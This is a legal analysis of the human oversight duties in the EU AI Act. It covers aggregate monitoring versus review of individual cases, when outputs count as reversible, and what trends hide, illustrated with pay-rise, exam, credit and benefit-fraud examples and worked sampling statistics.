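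The logging requirements are also evidence against human command without monitoring. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's post-market monitoring, and monitoring by deployers under Article 26(5). The legislators therefore expected deployers to monitor with records from the running system. An overseer who relies on design documents has no use for those records. Automatic recording makes monitoring possible, but someone must read the logs to learn from them that something is wrong.

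Affected people are often poorly placed to notice problems on the deployer's behalf. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and under Article 26(11) deployers of Annex III systems must inform people when the system makes or assists in decisions about them. Some of those people will complain, but an employee who receives no rise sees only one result and has little idea whether the system treated everyone else the same way. An employer who has someone look into complaints has also moved beyond command-only oversight to a modest form of selected case review.

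The provider might notice a fault and warn deployers, but it depends partly on them for information. Article 26(5) obliges deployers to inform providers "where relevant", and Article 72 names deployers as a possible source of the data that providers analyse. If each waits to hear from the other, a fault can continue for a long time before either learns of it.

Automatic alerts are a better answer. The head of personnel might never open a report, but get a message whenever the system refuses more than a set share of pay rises in a week. This arrangement could well satisfy Article 26(5), but it is aggregate monitoring, with software doing the routine part. Someone must also test the alert from time to time, because a lack of messages could mean either that the system has no faults or that the alert is broken.

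Article 14(4)(a) leads to the same result for providers. A provider that supplies a stop button but no way to follow the system has not enabled anyone to monitor it, even if its customers would have ignored the information. If the provider supplies good reports and the deployer never opens them, the provider may well have complied, but the deployer infringes Article 26(5).

An organisation therefore needs to do more than name an overseer. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the professional association for privacy specialists, warns companies that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. It recommends evidence that includes a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The Act doesn't list these items. But human-in-command oversight without ongoing monitoring lacks the trigger,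 because the overseer receives no information that could prompt intervention.

Banks and other financial institutions have a partial exception. If EU financial services law imposes internal governance rules on them, they fulfil the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by complying with those rules. A bank that uses AI to assess creditworthiness would therefore check those rules to see how closely it must monitor the system. The exception refers only to monitoring, so the bank still has to assign oversight to suitable people, and it presumably still has to suspend a system that presents a risk.

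### Whether "operation" means overall behaviour or individual outputs

Command with aggregate monitoring gives the overseer information from the running system, so it avoids the main objection to command only. Whether it is enough depends largely on what "operation" means in Articles 14(4)(a) and 26(5). Someone who follows good aggregate figures but never looks at an individual output is monitoring the system's operation if the word means its overall behaviour, but not if it means its individual outputs.

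The wording favours reading the duty as one to monitor the system's overall behaviour. Like point (e), point (a) of Article 14(4) refers to the system's operation and not to its output. It also links monitoring to an understanding of the system's "capacities and limitations", which are properties of the whole system. A single case cannot reveal an error rate, for instance, or many kinds of anomaly. One refused pay rise can look normal even if the system has refused everyone in the warehouse.

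Article 26(5) also fits this reading. Its duty to suspend applies to a system that presents a risk under Article 79(1). That article relies on EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. An occasional wrong refusal would not normally meet this test, so a deployer does not need to find every error to know when to suspend.

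There is also a good case for the other reading. A system that decides on pay rises only produces decisions, so it's somewhat artificial to claim to monitor its operation without ever looking at one. "Unexpected performance" can be a single bizarre result. The system's logs record events, and the legislators meant them to be used in monitoring. Above all, human oversight exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and these belong to individuals. If the system refuses one woman a rise because she is pregnant, the employer has violated her rights even if women on average do slightly better than men.

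The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to someone's death or infringes obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. Either can happen in a single case, so a deployer who sees only averages could miss an incident that it would have had to report immediately.

Neither reading works for every system. A small firm might use AI to rank fifteen applicants for its only vacancy of the year. With no trend to follow, the firm can monitor the system only by looking at how it ranked the applicants. A large employer whose system decides on thousands of pay rises a month can learn a lot from totals that reading individual files would never show. The better interpretation is that "operation" covers both overall behaviour and outputs, and that overseers must monitor whichever would reveal the anomalies that matter for that system. The word "duly"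 supports this, because it implies monitoring that is adequate for its purpose.

On that interpretation, command with aggregate monitoring can satisfy the monitoring duties for a system with many similar decisions and slow, correctable faults. The overseer needs figures that would change if something important went wrong. Wojdyło's parity check is not enough by itself, because a fault that deprives women and men of rises equally leaves the comparison unchanged. The overseer also needs a way to trace a suspicious total to the cases behind it. Article 14(4)(a) covers "detecting and addressing" anomalies, and an overseer can't address an unexplained jump in refusals without eventually reading some of them. Even a defensible version of this arrangement will therefore sometimes require case review.

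The Omnibus makes one kind of aggregate monitoring easier. Data protection law treats ethnic origin and health as special categories of personal data, but not sex, so an employer needs no special permission to compare the pay rises of women and men. The new Article 4a(2), which the European Parliament and Council added, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process special-category data exceptionally, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they apply a list of safeguards. For example, an employer could now check whether the system disadvantages disabled employees, if other data would not reveal this. Article 4a(2) does not itself require anyone to run such a check.

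### What the provider's own monitoring adds

Providers must run a post-market monitoring system for as long as their product is in use. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, this means collecting and reviewing experience from the product's use to identify any need for "corrective or preventive actions".

This closely resembles the corrective oversight in Wojdyło's argument. But if Article 72 already provides for that, Article 14 is more likely to have a further aim. Human oversight would add little to the Act if it only repeated, at each deployer's premises, what the provider must do anyway. A defender can fairly answer that the two duties involve different people and that a second check is useful, but this works only if the deployer's overseer sees something that the provider does not.

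The provider's monitoring cannot replace the deployer's, however good it is. A provider with two hundred customers may see that its pay-rise system performs well overall, while at one company a badly filled-in database field makes it refuse every part-time worker a rise. Article 26(4) makes the deployer responsible for the relevance and representativeness of the input data it controls, and the provider may never see that data.

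The provider's monitoring plan does not yet have an official template. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding one by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced this requirement with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt the plan to their own organisations. The guidance is to include a template that their recitals describe as voluntary. The new date leaves providers of Annex III systems three months before the main duties apply.

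It is also slightly unclear when Article 72 begins to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 2 August 2026 for providers of systems in certain Annex I products. This follows from the text, because the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to identify any system that Article 72 could apply to.

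### When the instructions ask for no monitoring

Deployers must monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". A deployer who uses only human-in-command oversight might therefore argue that it has nothing to monitor, because the instructions describe a stop button but don't mention following the system. Wojdyło raises a version of this problem when he asks what happens if a provider neglects to include any oversight measures. He doesn't answer it separately, but he concludes that deployers cannot simply choose to have no oversight, which suggests that the duty still applies.

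The wording of Article 26(5) supports that view. Deployers "shall monitor" on the basis of the instructions. The instructions determine which figures the deployer follows, how often and with what tools, but the duty exists regardless of them.

Still, the deployer has a reasonable excuse, and most of the blame belongs to the provider. Under Article 13(3)(d), the provider's instructions must contain the human oversight measures. Where relevant, they must also describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 14(4)(a) also requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can monitor it. A provider whose instructions leave all this out has infringed its own duties before the deployer starts using the system. Wojdyło points out that a market surveillance authority can order such a system's withdrawal from the market if it finds that the system presents a risk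 and does not comply with the Act.

So if the instructions omit monitoring, the main breach is the provider's, but that does not make command-only oversight lawful. The deployer can plausibly argue that it followed the instructions it had, which should count in its favour if an authority considers a fine. This excuse is weaker if the deployer noticed the omission and did not ask about it. It no longer applies once the deployer has reason to suspect a risk, because the duty to suspend use does not depend on the monitoring instructions.

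If the instructions do provide for monitoring, but only of totals, a deployer that follows them carefully is in a strong position under Article 26(5). The provider has to show that totals are enough for this system under Article 14(4)(a). This is probably the most secure legal basis for command with aggregate monitoring, so a deployer that wants this arrangement should check that the instructions provide for it before buying the system.

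An organisation that develops a system for its own use cannot rely on any of this, because it is both provider and deployer and so is responsible for the omission in the instructions. Under Article 25(1), a deployer can also become the provider, for instance by putting its name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifying one that remains high-risk. It is then responsible for the instructions too.

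### What public bodies and some companies must put in writing

Article 27 requires some deployers to describe their oversight to an authority, but it does not set a level of monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, these deployers must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A city council would have to carry out this assessment for the pay-rise system, but an ordinary manufacturer would not.

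The assessment must include the specific risks of harm to the people affected, a description of how the deployer implements the oversight measures in the instructions, and the measures it will take if the risks materialise. A council that relied on human-in-command oversight alone would find this difficult to complete, because it would have to explain how it would respond if the system began to treat some employees unfairly, when its overseer would not find out. The council must also update the information if it considers, while using the system, that any of it has changed, and it must notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results.

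On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft template for these assessments, which its AI Office developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and uses questions to guide deployers through it. Article 27(1) includes oversight, so the template should cover how the deployer implements it. The Commission has also drafted an explanatory notice on matters such as who must carry out an assessment and when, and is accepting comments on the template until 15 January 2027.

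Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. Under the Omnibus, they may refer to their data protection impact assessment, or include parts of it, instead of writing the same thing twice. Article 27 requires only a description of oversight, so completing the template will not prove that the oversight is adequate. But an authority that receives it will be able to see whether anyone monitors the system and compare the description with the provider's instructions.

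## Whether a person can still override a particular output

Article 14(4)(d) is the hardest part of Article 14 for human-in-command oversight to satisfy. An overseer who follows totals can often monitor a system's operation, but point (d) requires that overseers be able to decide about "any particular situation", and totals don't show individual cases. If an output can't be reversed, a person probably has to review each case before the output takes effect. If the organisation can undo the output, reviewing selected cases afterwards may be enough, provided that there is some way for wrong outputs to reach the overseer.

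In the European Commission's text, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system "or to otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output". The Act does not define these verbs, but the pay-rise system shows what they could mean. A head of personnel who settles one employee's rise by hand has chosen not to use the system. If the system has already proposed a refusal, they can disregard the proposal and start afresh, or override it and grant the rise. Once the refusal has taken effect, they can only reverse it, for instance by granting the rise with back pay.

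### Two readings of "or"

In his article for In Principle, Wojdyło asks whether point (d) contains one requirement or two. If there are two, the provider must make it possible both not to use the system in a particular situation and to disregard, override or reverse its outputs. Wojdyło thinks this would in practice ban systems whose outputs are irreversible, including many in critical infrastructure, medical devices and the sorting of alarm notifications. If there is only one, providing either option is enough.

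The ban would be somewhat narrower than Wojdyło suggests, because people can disregard an output even if acting on it would be irreversible. A surgeon, for example, can ignore software that recommends an irreversible operation. The ban would affect systems that act as soon as they produce an output, leaving no time for a person to step in, and these would still include a lot of control software.

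The word "or" in point (d) does not by itself settle whether a provider must offer both routes. In *Commission v France*, the Court of Justice (2005) had to decide whether it could impose both a lump sum and a periodic penalty on France when the Treaty provided for one "or" the other. Thirteen governments argued that the word meant a choice. The Court held that "or" can be alternative or cumulative depending on context, and it chose the cumulative sense because both penalties served the aim of making states comply. Its method applies to the AI Act more readily than its result, because the Court was deciding whether it was allowed to use both penalties, whereas the issue under point (d) is what a provider is required to offer.

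The context in the AI Act supports reading the provision as offering a choice of ways to escape a system's output, since the word "otherwise" suggests that not using the system is one of them. By contrast, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* lets providers test unfinished systems in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox only if the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". The legislators could therefore have explicitly required reversibility here too.

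The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* are probably the best evidence. Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider how far a person can override a harmful decision and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Difficulty of reversal is therefore a reason to regulate a system as high-risk, and it would be strange if it also kept the system off the market.

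### From a choice of routes to review of every case

Wojdyło resolves the ambiguity by looking at the purpose of point (d), which he takes to be avoiding a system's undesirable effects. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can disregard, override or reverse the outputs, the overseer can avoid the effects that way.
2. If they cannot, the only way left is to decide beforehand not to use the system in that situation.
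3. The overseer can make this decision only if they learn of the situation before the effect occurs.
4. They do not know in advance which case will go wrong, so they must be aware of every case.

He concludes that irreversible outputs require full case review, and that it is not enough to rely on human-in-command oversight, review only some cases, or review cases later.

The weakest point is the word "situation", which could mean a kind of situation instead of a single case. For example, an exam board might decide never to use monitoring software on candidates whose medical condition makes them move about. It would then have decided about a particular situation without following anyone's exam. The 2019 expert group's definition of human-in-command oversight, in *Human Agency and Oversight*, also refers to not using a system "in a particular situation". This wording is so close to point (d)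 that the legislators may have borrowed it. If so, they presumably thought that an overseer in command could meet the requirement.

This argument is stronger than it first appears, but it supports the expert group's version of human-in-command oversight, not Wojdyło's narrower one. Point (d) covers "any" particular situation, so a rule about categories is not enough by itself, because it handles only the situations that someone foresaw. For example, a candidate who mutters from nerves probably fits no category on the exam board's list.

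Reviewing "every case" can also take less work than the phrase suggests, because only outputs that could do irreversible harm need review. In an exam, those are the expulsions. But for a system that sorts emergency alarms, the dangerous output is a decision to ignore an alarm, and most of its outputs may be of that kind. Wojdyło counts such systems among those with irreversible outputs, but also uses them to illustrate review of selected cases. By his own reasoning, reviewing only selected cases would satisfy point (d) only if ignoring the unreviewed alarms could not cause irreversible harm.

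AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, is stricter in its non-binding guide. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even if there are many. It does not particularly recommend fully automated actions that a person could reverse later, because the effects on fundamental rights may be hard to undo. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient administers it.

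### What a person can still prevent or undo

Wojdyło classifies case review by when the overseer learns of a case and by how many cases they look at. "Before the effect" means after the system has produced its output but before any person or machine acts on it. The table shows what the overseer can still do about a wrong output.

| When the overseer looks | At every case | At selected cases |
|---|---|---|
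| Before the effect | Prevent any wrong output they recognise, including an irreversible one | Prevent wrong outputs among the selected cases; the others take effect without review |
| At the moment of effect | Not prevent the effect, but cut it short if it continues, or undo it if it is reversible | The same, for the selected cases only |
| Afterwards | Undo any wrong output that is still reversible | Undo reversible outputs among the selected cases |

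Aggregate monitoring is not in this table because its overseer does not look at individual cases. They can correct or stop the system, which may help people whose cases come later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organising oversight, illustrates the difference with software that transcribes what job applicants say and then evaluates them. The transcription may contain more errors for some applicants than for others. Someone overseeing the process in real time can ignore the evaluation and assess the applicant independently. For the person responsible for "systemic" oversight, the framework lists only warning colleagues and stopping the evaluation module. A warning can still help an individual applicant, but only if someone else is reviewing that applicant.

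According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person control each decision is the strongest and slowest kind of oversight, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases to review. This is a good reason to reserve full case review for outputs that nobody can correct later.

### Expelling students from an exam

In Wojdyło's example, an AI system monitors several thousand students sitting an exam at the same time and automatically removes anyone it flags for cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, and in that sense the decision is irreversible.

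An overseer who knows only the trends cannot protect a student who is wrongly expelled from an exam. Suppose that 4,000 students sit a three-hour exam and the system expels 40 of them, the same 1% as last year, including five who did nothing wrong. The overseer's figures look normal and do not distinguish the five from the rest. If the system instead expelled 200 students in the first ten minutes, an alert overseer would stop it and protect the remaining students, but the 200 would already have left the room.

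Wojdyło argues that the overseer must know in advance of every action that would lead to an expulsion, and have enough time to examine the case and decide. He thinks this is realistic, and the workload supports his view. Nobody has to watch the other 3,960 students, and if each of the 40 cases takes five minutes, the reviews take 200 minutes in total. That is slightly too much for one person during the exam, but two could manage unless many cases came at once.

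For a reviewer to be able to override a decision to expel a student from an exam, the system must delay the expulsion and show the reviewer the recording and the reason for the flag. The student must be able to keep writing during the review, because minutes lost to a lockout would be a small irreversible effect. The reviewer also needs the authority to let the student stay.

Wojdyło treats this kind of review as human-on-the-loop oversight, in which the system could go ahead unless someone objects. If the expulsion goes ahead whenever the reviewer does not respond in time, people could be expelled because the reviewer was overworked. Requiring approval for each expulsion, which is human-in-the-loop oversight, would be safer. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, follows a similar rule. The system may put households in a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone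 on its own".

The university could also avoid the problem by letting every suspect finish the exam, withholding the result, and having someone study the recording the next day. The system's output would then be a suspicion that a person could dismiss without having to rush. Cheats would finish the exam and some results would be late, but these seem minor drawbacks compared with expelling innocent people.

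### When an output counts as reversible

Wojdyło thinks that if people can disregard, override or reverse an output, human review can take place afterwards and be limited to selected cases, such as those that the people affected have challenged. He adds that best practice would include periodic checks of other results, even if no one has challenged them. A refused pay rise is a good example, because if an employee complains in April about a refusal in March, the employer can still look at the file, grant the rise and pay the difference.

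However, the employer must be able to override an output in practice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains useful questions for testing the ability in point (d), including how the system allows a timely reversal after an alert, how it logs reversals, and whether overseers can change outputs beyond a predefined set of exceptional cases. If the pay-rise software lets the head of personnel change a result only for reasons on a fixed menu, they cannot change it for an employee whose problem is unlisted, so the power does not extend to "any particular situation".

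An employee wrongly refused a pay rise loses almost nothing if the decision is soon corrected with back pay. If the correction comes two years later, they may have been refused a mortgage or left for another job, and back pay won't change that. An output can thus be reversible at first and become irreversible later, so organisations that rely on later review should work out how long they have to correct it. A monthly check might be fine for pay rises, but for a rejected job applicant it may come after someone else has signed the contract.

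Compensation should not count as reversal, because almost any harm can lead to a payment and hardly any output would then be irreversible. A better test is what the person would still be missing after the organisation had done everything it could to put things right. Under this test, the exam example depends on when the student can resit. A student who can resit next week has mainly lost some time and peace of mind, while one who must wait a year has lost much more, so Wojdyło's conclusion is much stronger for the second student.

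Article 14 expressly mentions reversing outputs, which would make little sense if the legislators had thought that harmful outputs of high-risk systems could never be reversed. Under Article 7, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as "easily corrigible or reversible", but that rule concerns which uses the Commission may add to the high-risk list, and an outcome that is not *easily* reversible may still be reversible with effort. If the same rule applied to Article 14, very few outputs might count as reversible. For example, an employer that refused a woman a rise because she was pregnant could not rely on later review, even if it could pay her everything it owed.

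AESIA nevertheless wants prior validation in a case that is partly about money. In its example of a system that proposes aid for families, a public official examines the applications one by one and sets the final amount. The agency wants this because the decision has a serious impact and because the system only makes proposals, so nothing has to happen immediately. Both reasons are persuasive. A family can receive missing aid later, but it may have gone without heating in the meantime. When waiting for a person does little harm, it is hard to justify acting first and correcting mistakes later.

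### Whether a complaint is enough

The most natural objection to human-in-command oversight under point (d) is that the power to override an output is useless if nobody knows about the case. The head of personnel may have full authority to reverse any refusal, but will never have occasion to use it if they read only averages.

A defender can reply that the Act requires an ability to override and that a complaint is enough to prompt its use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) states that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override, not that one be present. On this view, the employee tells the head of personnel what went wrong, and the head of personnel corrects it without having had to look for the case.

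Relying on complaints to prompt an override works quite well for reversible outputs, as long as the complaint reaches someone who can open the file and change the result. But handling complaints already involves reviewing selected cases, so it does not justify an arrangement in which the overseer sees only totals.

Complaints also reveal only some errors, since people often cannot tell that the system made a mistake. Even those who can may be afraid to challenge their employer, and they rarely complain about a mistake in their favour. Wojdyło's periodic checks of unchallenged results therefore matter, although he presents them only as best practice. Other EU laws give some people a right to human review, but that too is of limited use to someone who does not suspect an error.

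For irreversible outputs, the reply fails completely. The expelled student can complain that afternoon and win, but the exam is over.

### Systems that act faster than people can

Control systems in critical infrastructure are the hardest case for Wojdyło's interpretation, and he acknowledges that reviewing each process beforehand may be very difficult there. For example, a safety system in an electricity grid might cut off a district within a fraction of a second when a line overloads. If it does so wrongly, the operator can restore the power but cannot undo the harm to someone whose breathing machine stopped. The system also cannot wait for approval, because the overload might black out the whole region first.

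If point (d) always required case review before an irreversible effect, nobody could lawfully sell such a system. The legislators cannot have intended this, since they put AI safety components for electricity supply on the high-risk list and did not prohibit them. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably matter most here. They do not remove the need for a way to prevent or reverse undesirable effects, on which Wojdyło insists, but here the prevention would have to come before the individual case arises.

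The exception should cover only decisions that are too fast for a person to review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write and test software, offers a sensible rule. Human review is suitable when there is more time than a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, the action should stay within limits that people have set in advance. A grid operator would therefore let the system cut off the district by itself, but would have a person approve its plan for tomorrow's maintenance, because there are hours to read it.

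Reviewing one action also need not stop the rest of the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a way to hold an action for human approval while the system continues with tasks that do not depend on it. After the approval, the system checks the dependent actions against current readings before carrying them out. In a water utility, the system could keep scheduling repairs while an engineer took twenty minutes to decide whether to open a valve. The final check is important because the pressure might have changed in that time.

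For the decisions that are too fast, the operator has three main options:

- **Limits on use.** The operator decides where and when the system may act alone. It might exclude any district with a hospital, or switch to manual control during repairs.
- **Built-in constraints.** The provider builds in limits that the system cannot override, such as a maximum number of households that it may disconnect at once. Recital 73 provides for such constraints where appropriate.
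- **A safe state.** If something goes wrong, the system hands over to simpler equipment or to a person. For a train this may just mean stopping, but switching off a power grid is not safe.

These measures reduce how often the system makes mistakes within its limits and how bad those mistakes can be, but they do not correct an individual mistake when it happens. They also fit Melanie Fink's warning, reported by Leiden University, that a human should not be all that stands between a great decision and a complete disaster.

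Some scholarship supports regarding this as human oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to what a system does reaches structural limits with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. It proposes a repeated cycle of setting limits, inspecting what the system did and revising the limits, which resembles the anticipatory involvement that Baum and Laux describe. The paper maps its design requirements to the abilities in Article 14(4) and finds the approach compatible with them at first sight. But it concerns AI agents, not power grids, and a limit set in advance is a decision about "any particular situation" only if a situation can be a category of cases. That interpretation is much easier to accept where the only alternative is not using the system than where a person had time to check the output.

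The paper also suggests that the deployer could have a duty under Article 26 to work out the limits. This makes sense because a grid operator knows where its hospitals are and the provider may not. But the operator can set limits only if the provider made them adjustable before selling the system.

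## What trends reveal and what they hide

An overseer who follows only totals can find faults that nobody would notice from reading cases one at a time, such as a system refusing one group of people far more often than another. But the overseer can also miss hundreds of wrong decisions a month, because opposite mistakes cancel out and small faults look like ordinary variation. Totals also depend on case review, since an organisation often knows its error rate only because someone has examined individual cases.

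### What only totals show

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on people's loan applications, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. Each refusal may look reasonable by itself, even if the bank refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants with similar finances elsewhere. Someone has to count the refusals to discover that pattern. Totals are also the best way to notice drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those in the system's training data. If the share of borrowers who fail to repay rises from 2% to 3% in a year, the bank can see the rise in its repayment figures, but not in any single file.

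DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, had a disparity of this kind from 2012 to 2023. During that time, it gave students a risk score to help its staff decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived closer to their parents. None of these criteria refers to origin, so an official reading a file had no obvious reason to suspect discrimination.

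Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested the score with a method that does not need to know anyone's origin either. Their software starts with all the students in one group and repeatedly splits whichever group has the most uneven risk flags. They kept back a fifth of the data to check that the differences were not due to chance. Only afterwards did they compare the groups with totals from the national statistics office, which they used to estimate how many students in each had a non-European migration background. For 214,599 students in 2014, the results were:

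| Group that the software found | Students | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students only, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

A disparity does not prove that the flags were wrong. DUO had checked the true outcome for only 3,179 students, so Holstege and colleagues compared how often the score flagged each group rather than how often it was wrong. They warn that their tool alone cannot establish unlawful discrimination. But the Dutch government accepted that the checks had discriminated indirectly, apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

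DUO's staff selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. But they had not evaluated how the algorithm was working, PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports. The pattern became public partly because lawyers pooled their cases. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) describes a survey in which 32 lawyers reported defending students in 376 court cases and said that 367 of the students had a migrant background. This was not a random sample, but each lawyer had only about twelve cases on average, too few to be sure of a national pattern.

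DUO's score used simple rules rather than machine learning, so it might fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. In *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights argues for a broad reading of that definition because less complex systems can discriminate too.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select parents for checks on a benefit for time off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random sample indicates how often different groups of people make mistakes on their applications. Women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among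 people who had made no mistake, it was 2.4 times as likely to flag someone with a foreign background as someone with a Swedish one.

The model would have looked better on a different measure. It was right 1.2 times as often when it flagged people with a foreign background as when it flagged people with a Swedish background, and an agency that mainly wants its investigations to find something might prefer that measure. The agency later designed its own fairness test, which allowed a group's share of the people selected to almost double before anyone looked further. The model passed when Lighthouse Reports applied this test to the 2017 data, so an overseer who relied on the test would have had no reason to intervene.

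The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But an investigator can only clear a woman who has done nothing wrong. They do not see the similar men the model did not select, so they cannot correct how it selects people. The model is no longer in use. According to Computer Weekly, it was suspended after Sweden's data protection authority began an intervention in June 2025.

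The Swedish error rates exist only because investigators had checked each of thousands of applications for mistakes. Without such checks, an overseer using command with aggregate monitoring can count outputs but often cannot count errors. Some organisations learn about certain errors automatically, as a bank does when a borrower stops paying. But the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

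### A credit system with 20,000 applications a month

An invented example shows how much a trend can hide. Suppose the bank receives 20,000 applications a month, and its system approves 12,000 (60%) and refuses 8,000. The overseer tracks the approval rate.

**(a) Errors that cancel out.** Suppose the system wrongly refuses 3% of all applicants and wrongly approves another 3%. That is 600 of each, or 1,200 wrong decisions a month. Because the two errors offset each other, the approval rate is 60%, the same as if every decision were right. Some of the wrong approvals will eventually appear as unpaid loans, but the wrong refusals will not, so even a bank that monitors repayments carefully learns mainly about its wrong approvals.

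**(b) A small fault.** Leaving those errors aside, suppose that after a software update the system misreads foreign payslips and wrongly refuses 40 applicants a month whom it would previously have approved, or 0.2% of all applicants. Monthly approvals fall from 12,000 to 11,960, and the approval rate falls from 60.0% to 59.8%.

The overseer would not notice, because the rate is never exactly 60% anyway. Different people apply each month, and some months happen to bring slightly stronger applicants, much as 100 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 50 heads. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance movements. For a percentage, it is the square root of the share approved times the share refused, divided by the number of applications:

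√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0035, or about 0.35 percentage points

If only chance affected the approval rate, it would fall within two standard errors of 60%, or between 59.3% and 60.7%, in roughly 95% of months. A figure of 59.8% is well inside that range. Real approval rates vary more, since seasons, advertising and the economy also change who applies.

Breaking the total down by group could reveal the fault immediately. If 200 applicants a month have foreign payslips and the fault cuts their approval rate from the usual 60% to 40%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a fall of 20 points is very unlikely to be chance. But this works only if someone thought to track this group before the fault appeared. Tracking every group would create another problem, because a bank that follows 100 groups and investigates every rate outside the 95% range should expect about five false alarms a month.

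**(c) A random sample.** The bank could instead have people read some of the applications. To work out how many, start with the chance of missing the fault. If 0.2% of applications are affected, the chance that one randomly chosen application is unaffected is 99.8%, or 0.998. For two applications, it is 0.998 × 0.998, and each further application multiplies the result by 0.998 again. The bank wants to continue until the chance of having missed every affected case is down to 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of having included at least one. Logarithms give the number of multiplications needed, where p is the share of affected cases:

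n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.998) ≈ 1,497

The bank can save a lot of work by sampling only refusals, since the fault causes only wrong refusals. There are now 8,040 refusals, including the 40 wrong ones, so p rises to about 0.5% and the sample falls to about 601. (The formula slightly overstates both sample sizes because it allows for drawing the same file twice. Without repeats, they are about 1,440 and 580.) However, the bank would not find wrong approvals this way.

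A smaller monthly sample will also include an affected applicant sooner or later, but more people suffer in the meantime:

| Refusals read each month | Chance of including an affected applicant that month | Time until the chance reaches 95% | Applicants the fault has refused by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | About 12 months | 480 |
| 100 | 39% | About 6 months | 240 |
| 200 | 63% | About 3 months | 120 |
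| 601 | 95% | 1 month | 40 |

A reviewer can see an affected case without recognising the fault. A sample of 601 refusals would contain about three of the 40, and the reviewer would have to realise they were wrong, which people often fail to do. If the system also made the errors in (a), the sample would contain about 45 other wrong refusals, and someone would need to notice that three of the 48 involved foreign payslips.

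But even a small sample would readily reveal the larger problem. About 8% of all refusals would be wrong, so a competent reviewer who read 100 of them should find around eight wrong ones. The overseer would never have found this problem by watching the approval rate, however long they watched it. For a bank that can do only a little case review, this is probably the best argument for doing it.

The overseer can reduce the effect of chance by averaging the approval rate over several months, but this is slower. After 12 months, the standard error of the average is 0.1 points, so the fall of 0.2 points equals two standard errors. Even then, there is only about an even chance that the average will have dropped far enough to attract attention, and the system has already wrongly refused 480 people. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that nothing else affected approvals during the year.

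Trends reveal large faults much better than small ones. If the system wrongly refused 400 extra people a month, the approval rate would fall by two points and the overseer would probably notice in the first month. Small, steady faults go unnoticed the longest, and they may still be serious for each person they affect.

Once a trend has revealed a fault, the bank still has to find out whom it harmed. Tom Wills's article *Sweden*, for AlgorithmWatch, describes a case where this proved difficult. Officials at the Swedish Public Employment Service noticed that a system was not producing the letters to unemployed people that they had expected, which shows how a total can serve as a useful warning. Their review concluded that 10% to 15% of the system's decisions were probably wrong, but it was unclear whether the officials could identify and correct those decisions.

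### What nobody can recover from the totals

Without case review, an organisation loses some information that statistics cannot supply, because it was never in the records they are compiled from. Suppose an applicant missed three loan payments because she was in hospital, and the bank's data record only the missed payments. The system cannot take her hospital stay into account, and no chart of its decisions will reveal that it should have. Someone who reads her covering letter or telephones her can find out.

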